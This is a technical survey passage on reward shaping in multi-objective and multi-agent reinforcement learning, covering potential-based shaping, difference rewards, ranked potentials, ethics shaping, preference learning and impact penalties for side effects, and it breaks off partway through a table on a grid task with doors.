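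Neither result determines which equilibrium the agents will reach. Suppose two robots have to carry a long crate through either the north or the south corridor. The team's reward for delivery and dryness is (10, −3) if both go north and (8, −1) if both go south. If they choose differently, the crate doesn't move and the team gets no reward. With a weight of 0.5 on each objective, both corridors score 3.5. Both are equilibria, since neither robot can improve the score by switching alone.

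A potential that favours the south corridor can send both robots there early in training. The shaping rewards cancel once the robots have learned the corrections that follow, but by then each robot has a partner that goes south, so neither gains by switching. This would be true even if going south scored only 2.5. A bad potential can therefore leave a team with a worse result permanently, whereas it only delays a single agent.

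*Knowledge-Based Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mannion, 2017) gives an extreme example from a single-objective task in which herders share nine pastures. Agents with the plain team reward scored 7.23 out of a possible 11.77. Adding a potential that was higher in the middle pasture raised the score to 10.50, but the same hint, given as advice about actions, produced a score of only 0.47. The potential rewarded only the agents that reached the middle, while the advice encouraged every agent to go there. The resulting crowd was probably not an equilibrium, since a herder could have raised the team's score by leaving. Shaping preserves the equilibria, but independent learners may not reach any of them.

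### The beach problem

In *Reward shaping for knowledge-based multi-objective multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2018), Mannion, Devlin and colleagues compared potential-based shaping with difference rewards on a problem whose true Pareto front they could calculate. Fifty tourists start the day on two of a beach's five sections. Each tourist chooses once whether to stay or move to a neighbouring section, and then the day ends.

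The team has two objectives, *capacity* and *mixture*. For capacity, a section with x tourists adds x·e^(−x/3), which is highest when x is 3. Mixture depends on the tourists' types, with 35 tourists of one type and 15 of the other. Each section adds one fifth of its rarer type's share, so an evenly mixed section adds 0.1. With so many tourists, the team does best by overcrowding one section. The highest capacity score, 4.415, comes from putting 38 tourists on one section and three on each of the others. The highest mixture score comes from putting 42 on one section and one tourist of each type on each of the others.

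Consider capacity alone, and suppose 37 tourists are in the crowd and every other section has three. The last tourist has these options:

| Choice | Local reward | Team reward | Difference reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Join the crowd | 0.0001 | 4.415 | almost 0 |
| Join a section that has three | 1.054 | 4.365 | −0.049 |

The local reward favours leaving the crowd, but if tourists kept leaving until each section had ten, the team would score only 1.78. The team reward ranks the choices correctly, but the difference between them is only about 1 per cent of the score, and early in training two or three of the other tourists are also moving at random. The difference reward preserves this gap but removes the large contribution from the other sections.

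Mannion and colleagues tested two potentials, which they added to the weighted sum of the team's objectives. The "middle" potential is 1 on the middle section and 0 elsewhere, to encode the idea that one section should be sacrificed. The "spread" potential assigns a fifth of the tourists to each section, which is a poor strategy. They also tested a larger version with 100 tourists and a capacity of 5. They ran each method 50 times for 10,000 days. The hypervolume columns show the average per run as a percentage of the true front's hypervolume.

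| Reward | 50 tourists: solutions found | Hypervolume | 100 tourists: solutions found | Hypervolume |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difference | 12 of 12 | 99.7% | 16 of 19 | 99.3% |
| Team, with "middle" | 10 | 92% | 0 | 85% |
| Team, with "spread" | 1 | 73% | 0 | 59% |
| Team alone | 0 | 72% | 0 | 64% |
| Random moves | 0 | 70% | 0 | 48% |
| Local | 0 | 60% | 0 | 58% |

The counts include every solution the tourists produced on at least one day in any run, even through random moves, so they don't show which joint policies the agents learned to repeat. All the learning agents used equal weights, so they had no instruction to cover the front. The counts also exclude near misses. With 100 tourists, the "middle" agents matched none of the 19 solutions exactly, but their best results across all runs reached 97 per cent of the front's hypervolume.

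The comparison has another flaw. Mannion and colleagues rescaled the objectives before weighting them, but used different ranges for different rewards. With 50 tourists, a unit of mixture counted the same as 9.6 units of capacity under the team reward, but only 6.3 units under difference rewards, so the two groups of agents were aiming for slightly different trade-offs. This is unlikely to explain the large gap in hypervolume, though it could affect which solutions each group found.

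### The last move of the day

The terminal potential matters a great deal because each day has only one move. If a day ended with the middle section's potential still in place, each tourist who went there would keep a shaping reward of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The rescaled team reward is never more than 1, and one tourist can change it only slightly, so the agents would mostly learn to collect the shaping reward.

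The published algorithm avoids this. An earlier version of the study, *Analysing the Effects of Reward Shaping in Multi-Objective Stochastic Games* by Mannion, Duggan and Howley, ends each day with the extra move into an absorbing state. For a tourist in the middle, this move earns a shaping reward of −1, which cancels the bonus after the −1 is discounted by 0.9. The guarantee therefore applies, so the "middle" agents' advantage must come from how they learned.

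The potential's direct influence is also brief. A tourist's Q-values for the middle section start at zero and must fall to −1 to cancel the bonus fully. With α at 0.1 and three actions to correct, about 66 visits cancel nine tenths of it. For most of the 10,000 days, the potential mattered mainly through the habits the tourists had already formed in response to one another.

The algorithm is also flawed because it identifies a state only by the beach section. A tourist who stays in the same section uses the same Q-values for the real move and the extra one, so the correction for one can distort the other. Recording in the state whether the day is over would give the two moves separate Q-values.

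### Scheduling electricity generators

Mannion and colleagues (2017) tested potentials on a longer task. Ten generators must meet a changing demand for electricity with low fuel costs and low emissions. Nine agents each set the output of one generator every hour, and the tenth generator supplies the rest. A third objective penalises plans that push the tenth generator beyond its limits. All the agents receive the same weighted sum of the three objectives.

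The "high" potential was meant to encourage high output, and the "low" potential was meant to encourage low output. The "mixed" potential encouraged low output from four generators and high output from the other five. The printed formulas have the opposite effect, because the "high" potential decreases as output rises and the "low" potential increases. Anyone reusing them should check the sign.

In 24-hour episodes, the "high" and "mixed" potentials both improved on the plain team reward, with no statistically significant difference between them, and the "low" potential made the results worse. Mannion and colleagues then ran the generators continuously for 480,000 hours and measured performance over the second half. This tests equilibrium selection more cleanly because it has no final state whose potential could distort the result.

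| Potential | Fuel cost ($ billion) | Emissions (billion lb) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High | 27.54 | 3.89 |
| Mixed | 27.97 | 3.82 |
| None | 28.24 | 4.06 |
| Low | 29.59 | 5.68 |

The "high" potential gave the lowest cost and the "mixed" potential the lowest emissions. Both gave lower cost and lower emissions than the plain team reward. As with the two corridors, the two results were almost equal by the measure the agents were trained on. Leaving penalties aside, their weighted sums of cost and emissions differ by less than half a per cent. With the two potentials, the agents apparently learned different joint policies of similar value, and Mannion and colleagues suggest that designers could use this effect to express preferences.

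In their 2018 study, Mannion and colleagues added difference rewards to the 24-hour task, using a counterfactual in which the agent's generator kept its output from the previous hour.

| Reward | Daily cost ($ million) | Daily emissions (thousand lb) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Difference | 2.66 | 333 |
| Team, with "high" | 2.72 | 368 |
| Team alone | 2.76 | 391 |
| Local | 4.11 | 2,883 |

When a randomly chosen generator failed halfway through training, the agents with difference rewards also adapted fastest. An evolutionary algorithm from earlier work found schedules about 5 per cent cheaper and 7 per cent cleaner than the agents' schedules, but the learning agents can keep adjusting while the system runs.

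Using difference rewards requires knowing the exact formula for the team reward, observing every agent's state and action, and sending each agent its own feedback. Mannion and colleagues note that a program can estimate the counterfactual when the formula is unknown, but the estimate comes with no guarantee. With potential-based shaping, an agent needs only the team reward and its own potential function.

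### Do difference rewards keep the Pareto relation?

The 2018 paper also gives a proof that difference rewards preserve the Pareto relation between an agent's actions. If, in a given state and with the other agents' actions fixed, action 1 earns a higher team reward than action 2 on some objective, it also earns a higher difference reward. This is because the counterfactual subtracted from the team reward leaves the agent out, so it is the same for both actions. The argument applies to every objective, so the same actions dominate under both rewards.

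The proof assumes deterministic transitions and compares immediate rewards. That is enough for the beach problem, where the reward for one move is the whole return. In a longer task, an agent's early actions can change what the others do later, which also changes the later counterfactuals.

Suppose robot A can either deliver a parcel worth 1 or hold a door open for robot B, which delivers a parcel worth 5 on the next move. Let γ be 1.

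| A's first move | Team return | A's difference reward, first move | Second move | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deliver the small parcel | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Hold the door | 5 | 0 | 5 − 5 = 0 | 0 |

By the second move, B is already through the door and would deliver its parcel without A, so A gets no credit. If both robots stay dry whether or not A holds the door, holding it dominates not holding it under the team reward but is dominated under difference rewards. The proof therefore doesn't extend to long-run returns, even when nothing is random.

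It would extend if the designer computed the counterfactual for the whole episode by simulating it from the start without A. B would then never get through the door, and A's total would be 5 if it held the door or 1 if it chose the small parcel. The amount subtracted now depends only on the other agents' policies, so it can't change how A's policies rank. But the designer has to simulate an extra episode for every agent. The result is also narrower than the one for potentials, which covers comparisons between joint policies that differ for several agents.

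The generator experiment breaks another of the proof's conditions, because the default output is one that the agent itself chose an hour earlier. According to the published formulas, the cost part of an agent's difference reward is its generator's cost in the last hour minus its cost in this one. Without discounting, these rewards telescope to the first cost minus the last, so an agent would gain nothing by running cheaply in between. With discounting, an agent that runs continuously has a return of

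f₀ − (1 − γ)(f₁ + γf₂ + γ²f₃ + …)

where f is the generator's cost in each hour. The agents used a γ of 0.75, so running costs kept a quarter of their weight. The penalties don't cancel in the same way, so the balance between the objectives may have changed too. The method worked well on this task, but the proof can't explain why.

In *ARMS*, Abboud and Gal (2026) learn a shaping reward for several agents from rankings of past episodes. They prove that if the new reward ranks every possible episode in the same order as the original, each agent's best responses and the Nash equilibria stay the same. The proof requires deterministic transitions, because a ranking doesn't show how much better one episode is than another. For example, a guaranteed return of 6 is better than a coin flip between 0 and 10, but if a new reward turned the 6 into a 4, the ranking of the outcomes would be unchanged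 and the coin flip would be better. In grid-world tests, the method helped agents learn from less experience. When they explored too little, the learned reward could reinforce cycles of poor behaviour. The method doesn't cover vector rewards.

### Credit without weights

The agents in the beach and generator experiments learned from a weighted sum, even when the designer had first computed difference rewards for each objective. *Multi-Objective Credit Assignment for Multiagent Systems* (Thakar, Dixit and Tumer, 2024) proposed measuring an agent's contribution by hypervolume, which needs no weights. Their evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of teams and breeds new teams from the better ones. An agent's credit is the hypervolume that a set of teams loses when a default policy replaces that agent's policy.

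For example, suppose two teams have outcomes of (10, 4) and (6, 8). With the reference point (0, 0), they dominate an area of 64. If replacing one member of the second team lowers its outcome to (6, 5), the area falls to 46, so that member's credit is 18. If replacing another member lowers the outcome to (5, 8), the area is 60 and the credit is 4. Credit also depends on the rest of the population, so if a third team had also achieved (6, 8), both members' credit would be zero.

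Using credit this way is less risky than putting it into a reward, because the algorithm still decides which teams to keep by their real outcomes. It uses credit only to choose which members' policies to combine in new teams, so poor credit can slow the search but can't make a bad team count as a good one.

Thakar and colleagues tested the method with teams of ten simulated rovers that had to observe two types of target. They compared it with NSGA-II, a standard evolutionary algorithm, and with a simplified version that gave every member of a team the same credit, the hypervolume of the whole set. Both versions of the method beat NSGA-II. The simplified version did considerably better than the full method in the easier environment, but the full method did slightly better in the harder one, where rewards were sparse. They ran each algorithm only five times.

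Thakar and colleagues conclude that any roughly suitable credit for individual agents helps. The simplified version is weak evidence for this, because its credit doesn't separate useful members from useless ones on the same team. Both new versions also bred teams differently from NSGA-II, choosing each member separately from the whole population, which may account for much of the improvement. Hypervolume also requires the designer to choose a reference point worse than any outcome that should count, and the time needed to compute it grows exponentially with the number of objectives.

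Later results are more favourable. Thakar (2026), in *Towards Multiagent Coordination under Multiple Objectives and Sparse Rewards*, reports improvements of up to 20 per cent when rewards are sparse. In one example, the most valuable targets gave a reward only if the rovers observed them at the same time. The team with hypervolume credit found them and scored (19.5, 16.5), while a version without it scored (15.5, 15.5).

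Thakar points out that researchers have mostly studied coordination, conflicting objectives and sparse rewards separately. Thakar proposes training agents on one sparse objective at a time, blending the resulting policies into a range of trade-offs, and then using hypervolume credit to fine-tune whole teams. So far, the blending method works only for single agents. Potential-based shaping could help with the first stage, where each agent has a single objective and the main difficulty is finding any reward at all.

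## Expressing priorities among objectives

Suppose a designer wants the delivery robot to stay dry, and gives the puddle a potential of −2 and every other square a potential of 0. With γ at 0.9, moving into the puddle gives a shaping reward of −1.8. Moving on to the goal gives +2, which is discounted to 1.8 at the start of the trip. The two cancel, so the puddle route still returns 9, the top-row route still returns 7.29, and a robot that optimizes only for delivery still goes through the water.

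Mannion and colleagues describe a potential as a way to "express a preference for an agent to reach certain system states". But if the potential doesn't change which policies are best, it isn't obvious how it could express a lasting preference.

### What a potential can still influence

Stopping training early could leave the robot preferring the dry route. With α at 0.5 and all Q-values at zero, the robot's first step into the puddle lowers the Q-value of that move to −0.9, so it tries going up instead. If random moves become rare before it has completed the puddle route a few times, it will keep to the dry route. But this preference depends on the robot not having learned the value of the puddle route, so more training can remove it.

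A potential can also influence the choice between policies of equal or nearly equal value, as it did in the generator experiments. Mannion and colleagues suggested using this effect to bias learning towards an objective. Ties also occur with a single agent. If the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal and γ is 1, every route that is certain to reach the goal has a return of 1. The theorem doesn't determine which of these routes the agent will learn, so a potential may affect the choice, but it isn't guaranteed to.

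Otherwise, one of the theorem's conditions must fail. The potential may be non-zero at the end of an episode, the shaping term may use the wrong discount factor, or the agent may choose by a non-linear rule. The shaping term then changes the goal, even if the designer did not intend it to.

### A potential built from ranked requirements

*Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications* (Berducci, Aguilar et al., 2021) presents a potential meant to put safety before the task and the task before comfort. Its main example is a car that must never hit the walls of a track and must complete a lap in a limited time. The car should also stay near the centre, keep its speed between a minimum and a maximum, steer gently and change its commands smoothly.

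The designer writes each requirement as a condition f(s) ≥ 0 with a keyword:

- *ensure*, for a safety condition that must hold at every step
- *achieve* or *conquer*, for a target that the agent must reach once, or reach and then maintain (each task has exactly one target)
- *encourage*, for a comfort condition that should hold as often as possible.

An agent can complete the task while breaking comfort requirements, and sometimes it has to break them. In one test, a cart balancing a pole must pass under a hanging obstacle. The comfort requirement is to keep the pole nearly upright, but an upright pole would hit the obstacle, so the cart has to let the pole tip and then recover.

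Each requirement gets a score between 0 and 1. A safety requirement scores 1 if its condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The other requirements also score 1 when their conditions hold, but a violation lowers the score gradually, to

1 − f(s)/l

where l is the lowest value that f can take. The car's minimum comfortable speed is 2 metres per second, so f is its speed minus 2. If its lowest possible speed is 0, l is −2. At 1.5 metres per second, f is −0.5 and the score is 0.75.

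The potential Ψ multiplies each score by the scores of all the more important requirements, then adds up the results. With one safety score S, a target score T and comfort scores C₁, C₂ and so on, it is

Ψ = S + S·T + S·T·(C₁ + C₂ + …)

Suppose the car is safe, has driven half the lap and has a single comfort score of 0.8. Its potential is 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.9. If it hits a wall, S and the whole potential drop to 0, however far or comfortably it has driven. Comfort counts for nothing at the starting line and gains weight as the lap progresses, whereas a plain sum of the scores could give a car parked there full credit for comfort.

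The ranking is strict for safety, because every safe state has a higher potential than every unsafe one. The ranking of the target over comfort is looser. A car that has finished the lap with a comfort score of 0 has a potential of 2, while one that has driven 70 per cent of it with a comfort score of 1 has a potential of 2.4. More comfort requirements would widen this gap.

### Tests in simulation and on race cars

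Berducci and colleagues tested the potential on five simulated tasks, training agents for one to three million steps. The environment's reward was 1 for satisfying the target and 0 otherwise, and a safety violation ended the episode. They compared the potential with rewards that experts had designed for each task, and with two weighted sums that treated every requirement as an objective. One sum used equal weights, and the other used 1 for safety, 0.5 for the target and 0.25 for comfort. The table gives the percentage of test episodes in which the agent stayed safe and reached the target.

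| Task | Ranked potential | Expert reward | Equal weights | Decreasing weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drive a lap | 73 | 74 | 69 | 75 |
| Follow another car | 99 | 97 | 73 | 81 |
| Land a spacecraft near an obstacle | 91 | 72 | 91 | 91 |
| Walk on two legs | 96 | 99 | 40 | 43 |
| Walk over holes and obstacles | 85 | 29 | 3 | 3 |

The ranked potential was the only method that did well on every task. The weighted sums performed comparably on three of the five but failed at walking. Two methods that scored behaviour with temporal logic did worse, and one of them never completed four of the five tasks. Berducci and colleagues explain that when a formula reduces all the requirements to one score, a dominant requirement can mask the others.

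The journal version, *HPRS* (Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues, 2025), added the cart with the hanging obstacle and two simulated walking robots, one four-legged and one humanoid. Across all eight tasks, the ranked potential came within 5 per cent of the best method.

Both versions also use a *policy-assessment metric*, which plays no part in training, to evaluate behaviour. It gives 1 point for safety, 0.5 for reaching the target and up to 0.25 for the share of time in which comfort requirements hold. Any safe episode therefore outscores any unsafe one, and a safe episode that reaches the target always outscores a safe one that doesn't.

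The team also ran the trained driving policies on real one-tenth-scale cars. They had trained the policies on simulated copies of their laboratory's tracks, randomly varying details such as sensor noise so that the policies would tolerate differences between the simulator and reality. One car drove a full lap of a 21-metre track, and another followed a lead car at a comfortable distance. These were demonstrations, and the team reported no success rates for the real cars.

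### What made the driving more comfortable

Berducci and colleagues state that their shaping term preserves the best policies of the original reward, which doesn't include comfort. If the claim held exactly, the comfort scores could help the car learn or affect which of several equally good policies it chooses, but they could not make a comfortable lap better than a rough one.

The comfort scores clearly did something. The team trained the driving agent with and without them, and measured how often it met each requirement.

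| Comfort requirement | With comfort scores | Without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Near the centre | 39% | 33% |
| Above the minimum speed | 48% | 89% |
| Below the maximum speed | 99% | 36% |
| Gentle steering | 27% | 8% |
| Smooth commands | 70% | 32% |

With the scores, the car steered more gently and drove more slowly, often below the minimum comfortable speed. Results in the other tasks were also mostly positive. The walking robots kept their bodies at a comfortable angle much more often, though the spacecraft's behavior hardly changed.

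The shaping term breaks two of the theorem's conditions, and each gives the agent a reason to prefer comfort. It has the form

F = Ψ(s′) − Ψ(s)

This is correct only if γ is 1, as the proof assumes. But the 2021 experiments used a γ of 0.99. Over an episode of H moves, the shaping rewards then add up to

γ^(H−1) Ψ(s_H) − Ψ(s₀) + (1 − γ)[Ψ(s₁) + γΨ(s₂) + … + γ^(H−2) Ψ(s_(H−1))]

The last part rewards the agent with 1 per cent of the current potential at every step along the way, before discounting. Because the potential includes comfort, driving comfortably has become an objective.

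These rewards can differ between laps by more than the reward for finishing. Over a lap of 100 moves with steady progress, they total about 0.53 more if all five comfort scores stay at 0.8 than if all five stay at 0.4. The reward for finishing, discounted over the same lap, is 0.37.

Both versions of the method break the other condition, that the potential be zero when the episode ends. The formula gives a finished lap a potential of at least 2, so the car keeps a bonus for being comfortable as it crosses the line. In the two laps above, this bonus adds another 0.74 to the comfortable lap's lead. The published proof does not account for this because it subtracts Ψ(s) from the value of every state, including terminal states, which have no future reward to subtract it from.

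The car's lower speed is further evidence that the goal had changed. With γ at 0.99, the original reward gives a higher return when the car finishes sooner, so a slow, comfortable lap is not optimal under that reward. Unfinished training could also have contributed. A run with the correct discount factor and a zero terminal potential would separate the two explanations.

The terminal potential also changes how the car responds to danger. Suppose γ is 1 and the car has driven 90 per cent of the lap with a comfort score of 1. It can attempt a difficult last corner, which it survives 60 per cent of the time, or stop and wait for the time limit.

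| Choice | Original return | With the final potential |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempt the corner | 0.6 | 0.6 × (1 + 3) = 2.4 |
| Stop and wait | 0 | 1 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.8 |

The original reward favours the attempt, even if the car would survive only 1 per cent of the time, because crashing and waiting both earn 0. A designer who ranks safety above finishing would want the car to wait, and the shaped reward favours waiting. In this case, the shaped reward reflects the designer's ranking better than it would have if the guarantee had held. But the car would still attempt the corner if its chance of success were above 70 per cent, so the shaped reward trades safety against finishing rather than giving safety absolute priority.

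The driving results fit this pattern. With the expert reward, the car was safe in 74 per cent of episodes and finished the lap in all of those. With the ranked potential, it was safe in 97 per cent but finished in only 73 per cent, so in about a quarter of episodes it stayed safe without finishing. But the weighted sums produced similar figures, so the terminal potential isn't the only possible cause.

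*Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Berducci and Grosu, 2022) uses the discounted shaping term γΨ(s′) − Ψ(s), but removes safety from the potential Ψ. Each safety requirement becomes a constraint that limits the expected number of violations. The algorithm estimates a new policy's violations from recorded experience and accepts the policy only if it is unlikely to have more violations than the old one.

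On a cart-pole task, the constrained method learned more slowly than ordinary training when the learning rate was well chosen. At ten times that rate, ordinary training swung between safe and unsafe behaviour, while the constrained method improved steadily. Comfort remains in the potential, so in theory it can only guide learning. A ranked potential suits a designer who has measurable requirements and wants the agent to learn quickly. If the ranking has to determine the final behaviour, it should also appear in the goal or constraints.

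### Adding ethical rewards to the goal

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* distinguishes task rewards, which express the intended behaviour, from potential-based terms, which help the agent converge. A designer with a preference would then add an ordinary reward for it, and the hard part is deciding what to reward and how much.

In 2018, Wu and Lin proposed *ethics shaping*, which takes the preference from records of human behaviour. They assume that most of what people do is ethical, whatever their task. A program learns how often people choose each action in each situation. The agent then loses reward for actions people avoid and gains reward for actions they usually take. The designer can write a reward for the task alone, without listing every norm the agent should respect.

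Suppose that, in the records, people nearly always walk around puddles, and the delivery robot gets a penalty of 2 for entering one. The puddle route's return falls from 9 to 7, below the top-row route's 7.29. Unlike the potential of −2 at the start of this section, the penalty is never cancelled out later, so it changes the best policy.

With a penalty of 1.5, the puddle route would still have been ahead at 7.5, so the human data determines the direction of the preference but not how large the penalty must be. The data can also be misleading, because people may avoid an action because it is tiring rather than wrong, or do something harmful out of habit. Ethics shaping therefore suits tasks with many small, widely shared norms, where good records exist and an occasional violation is tolerable.

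In 2021, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues addressed how large the reward should be. They start with a vector reward that has one component for the task and another for ethical behaviour. They then look for an ethical weight large enough that every policy that maximises the weighted sum is as ethical as possible and performs the task best among equally ethical policies.

For the delivery robot with the ramp, let the weight on delivery be 1 and the weight on dryness be w. The dry route has to beat both alternatives:

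7.29 > 9 − w, so w > 1.71

7.29 > 8.1 − 0.7w, so w > 1.16

Any weight above 1.71 guarantees that the best policy stays dry. The method finds such a weight by computing the outcomes that are best for at least one weighting, so the designer doesn't have to guess. The agent can then learn with an ordinary single-objective algorithm.

Rare violations need much larger weights. If a shortcut gained 1.71 on delivery but got the robot wet only once in a hundred trips, the weight would have to exceed 171. Finding a sufficient weight requires knowing what the competing policies achieve, or estimating it well, which is harder in a large environment. The guarantee also covers only the best policy, so an agent can still make mistakes while learning. This method is better when the ethical requirement is precise, the environment is small enough to analyse, and compliance matters more than task performance.

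### Preferences stated in words

Some preferences change too often to recalculate the weights each time. In *VORTEX*, Xiong and Tambe (2025) consider a public health programme that telephones pregnant women to keep them engaged with care. Software already decides whom to call, but the programme's managers may want to adjust its decisions with a sentence such as "prioritise older mothers slightly more."

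Their method keeps the existing reward and asks a language model to write bonuses for calling particular groups. It then repeats four steps:

1. The language model proposes a set of bonuses.
2. The existing software finds the best calling policy for the original reward plus the bonuses.
3. The program measures the change in the original reward and in each group's share of the calls.
4. It describes the changes in words and adds the description to the language model's next prompt.

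Xiong and Tambe call this reward shaping, but the bonuses are not potential-based. Every call to an older mother earns a bonus that no later term cancels, so the method can shift calls from one group to another.

The test simulated 800 mothers, with up to 400 calls a week for 50 weeks. The original reward was 0.8 a week for each engaged mother and 0.2 for each disengaged one. In a run that favoured older mothers, the language model proposed adding a bonus of 0.02 for calling an older mother and a penalty of 0.01 for calling a younger one. Older mothers' share of the calls rose from 47.6 to 53.3 per cent, while the original reward fell by 63 points, or less than 1 per cent, to 8,511.

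A preference for low-income mothers produced a larger shift, raising their share of calls from 22 per cent under the original policy to 75 per cent. Every preference tested lowered the original reward. An earlier method, in which a language model writes the whole reward, sometimes gave the preferred group more calls, but its results fluctuated and its performance on the original goal collapsed in one round.

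The automatic feedback can recommend further changes after a target has been met. In the run that favoured older mothers, the target was 50 per cent of calls. After the share reached 53.3 per cent, the feedback reported success but, in the same message, recommended raising the bonus to reach 50 per cent. The language model did not change the bonuses.

Xiong and Tambe prove that the method converges to a point on the Pareto front, but they assume that the calling software finds the true optimum and that the language model's changes are, on average, in the right direction. A user would want to know whether these assumptions hold. The proof also states that every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes some weighted sum of the objectives, which is false for a front with a dent, such as the delivery robot's. A later step assumes that the problem is convex, which rules out dents.

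The method suits organisations that have a trusted objective and preferences people can state only roughly, as long as someone can measure the effect of each change and undo the change if needed. It is a poor choice for enforcing a firm safety rule, because the language model chooses the size of the bonus and nothing guarantees that it will be large enough.

### Preferences learned from comparisons

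The methods above need at least one reward written in advance. People who can't write one may still be able to watch two examples of behaviour and choose the better one. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Luan and Jia, 2025) uses such choices to learn a whole vector reward.

For each comparison, a teacher sees two short segments of behaviour and a weight vector w, and says which segment is better under those weights. A neural network r̂ assigns a reward vector to every state and action. If R̂₀ and R̂₁ are the discounted totals of these vectors over the two segments, the predicted probability that the teacher prefers segment 1 is

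1 / (1 + e^(w·R̂₀ − w·R̂₁))

Training adjusts the network so that its predictions match the teacher's answers. An answer gives information about the speed reward alone when speed has all the weight, and about the trade-off when the weights are mixed. The agent learns one policy that takes the weights as an input, so a user can change priorities later without retraining it, for example by giving safety more weight when a self-driving car is in bad weather.

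Mu and colleagues used a program as the teacher, with answers based on the true rewards. They compared their agents with ones that received the true rewards directly. In Deep Sea Treasure, both kinds of agent did about equally well on average across random weights. In a task where the agent gathers gold and gems, agents trained on the learned rewards achieved a lower hypervolume, perhaps because the network was imprecise about rare rewards.

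In simulations of energy storage and motorway driving, agents trained on learned rewards scored higher than those trained on the true rewards. The teacher's answers contained no information about the goal beyond the true rewards, so the learned rewards must have helped by making learning easier, much as shaping does. Each feedback session required 3,000 comparisons, with 300 pairs of segments judged under each of 10 weight vectors. A person might find it hard to judge driving under a weight of, for example, 0.3 on speed.

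Training a single reward network also assumes that the feedback is consistent. Suppose one person always prefers the faster of two segments and another always prefers the slower. Pooling their answers gives each segment half the preferences, so the network learns that speed doesn't matter, even though it matters to both people.

*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) learns a separate reward model for each teacher, treats each teacher's reward as an objective, and trains a set of policies with different weights on the teachers. The people involved can then compare the resulting trade-offs instead of having a program average their views in advance.

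They tested the method on four simulated tasks, mostly with two programmed teachers who disagreed. Agents that pooled the answers or averaged the learned rewards made little progress. A version of Mu and colleagues' method did better, but on a hopping robot it reached a hypervolume of 2.27 million, compared with 3.67 million for separate models. On the other three tasks, the differences between the two were within the normal variation between runs.

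The standard setting used 3,900 comparisons per teacher, though 260 were enough for adequate policies on a simulated running robot. The method still worked when up to 15 per cent of the answers were wrong. In a small test with two human teachers, one preferred fast running and the other calm, low-effort movement. Each made 200 comparisons in under half an hour, and the agent learned a gait that partly satisfied both. The teachers were members of the research team, so the test doesn't show how well the method works with people unfamiliar with it.

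Learning rewards from comparisons makes most sense when people recognise good behaviour but can't define it, or when several people want different things. A mistaken reward model can change the goal, a risk Müller and Kudenko avoided by using their learned score as a potential. A designer who already has a reliable task reward, and wants the comparisons only to show the agent how to earn it, should do the same. If comparisons are the only statement of what people want, they have to go into the reward itself, and the designer needs to check the resulting behaviour with the people who made the comparisons.

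## Building a potential that penalises side effects

People can state a preference about an outcome, or compare two examples of behaviour by it, only if they have thought of that outcome, and there are many side effects that nobody has thought of. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box. If a vase stands in its way, the robot will probably knock it over. The designer can add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but the room may also contain furniture, cables and people, and the list of penalties will eventually miss something.

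A more general approach is to penalise change itself. People have often arranged their surroundings to suit them, so an unplanned change is more likely to be bad than good. Such a penalty is usually called an *impact regulariser*. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, describe early results as promising for some types of side effect but find that important problems remain. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split the penalty into a *baseline state* and a measure of how far the environment has moved from it.

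### A second reward calculated from the state

*A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important* (Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert) describes low-impact learning as having two objectives, the task and safety, and notes that earlier work typically combined them in a weighted sum. *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2021) keeps the impact penalty as a separate objective and gives it a potential-based form.

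An *impact potential* is zero in the baseline state and falls as the environment moves away from it. If s_b is the baseline state and d is a measure of distance, it can be written as

Φ(s) = −d(s, s_b)

On each move, the agent receives the task reward and, as a second component, the change in the impact potential:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

An action that disturbs the environment receives a negative impact reward, and one that reverses a disturbance receives a positive one. A program can calculate this reward from its observations of the environment, so nobody has to write a penalty for each kind of damage. Vamplew and colleagues therefore call the approach task-independent, and add that a designer could combine it with a hand-written penalty.

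A potential-based term is usually useless as an objective because it adds up to the same total under every policy. The impact term's total can differ between policies because its potential keeps its value when the episode ends.

### What the agent pays for

Without discounting, the impact rewards over an episode of H moves telescope to

Φ(s_H) − Φ(s₀)

If the baseline is the starting state, Φ(s₀) is zero and the total is Φ(s_H), the potential of the final state, so only changes that remain at the end reduce the total. For example, a robot loses some impact reward when it moves a vase aside and gets the same amount back if it puts it back before finishing. If it breaks the vase, it never recovers the loss.

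The total can't rise above zero because Φ is never positive, so the agent can't gain reward overall by making a mess and clearing it up. If it were rewarded for clearing up but not penalised for the mess, it could repeat the cycle forever, like the bicycle agent that rode in circles.

The terminal potential must be zero when shaping should leave the best policy unchanged. Here, setting it to zero would erase the preference, because a robot that had broken the vase would get its whole penalty back on the final move, as if it had repaired the damage. Every policy would then have an impact total of zero. Adding a move into an absorbing state with zero potential would have the same effect.

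The potential must also keep its value when an episode ends at a time limit. Otherwise, an agent that has done damage can avoid the penalty by waiting for time to run out. Designers who reuse shaping software written for policy invariance should check how it handles both kinds of ending.

### The Doors task

A small grid task in the 2021 study shows the effect of this reward. The agent has to travel from a start square to a goal, either straight through some doors or along a longer corridor around them. Opening or closing a door takes one time step, and an open door stays open until the agent closes it. *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2021) also uses this task.

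The task reward is −1 per time step and 50 for reaching the goal. The impact potential is 0 when all the doors are closed and −1 when at least one is open. The agent has three sensible routes:

| Route | Moves | Task return | Total from the impact potential | Total if every step with a door open costs 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Through the doors, leaving them open | 6 | 44 | −1 | Negative |
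| Through the doors, closing them | 8 | 42 | 0 | Negative |
| Around by the corridor | 10 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

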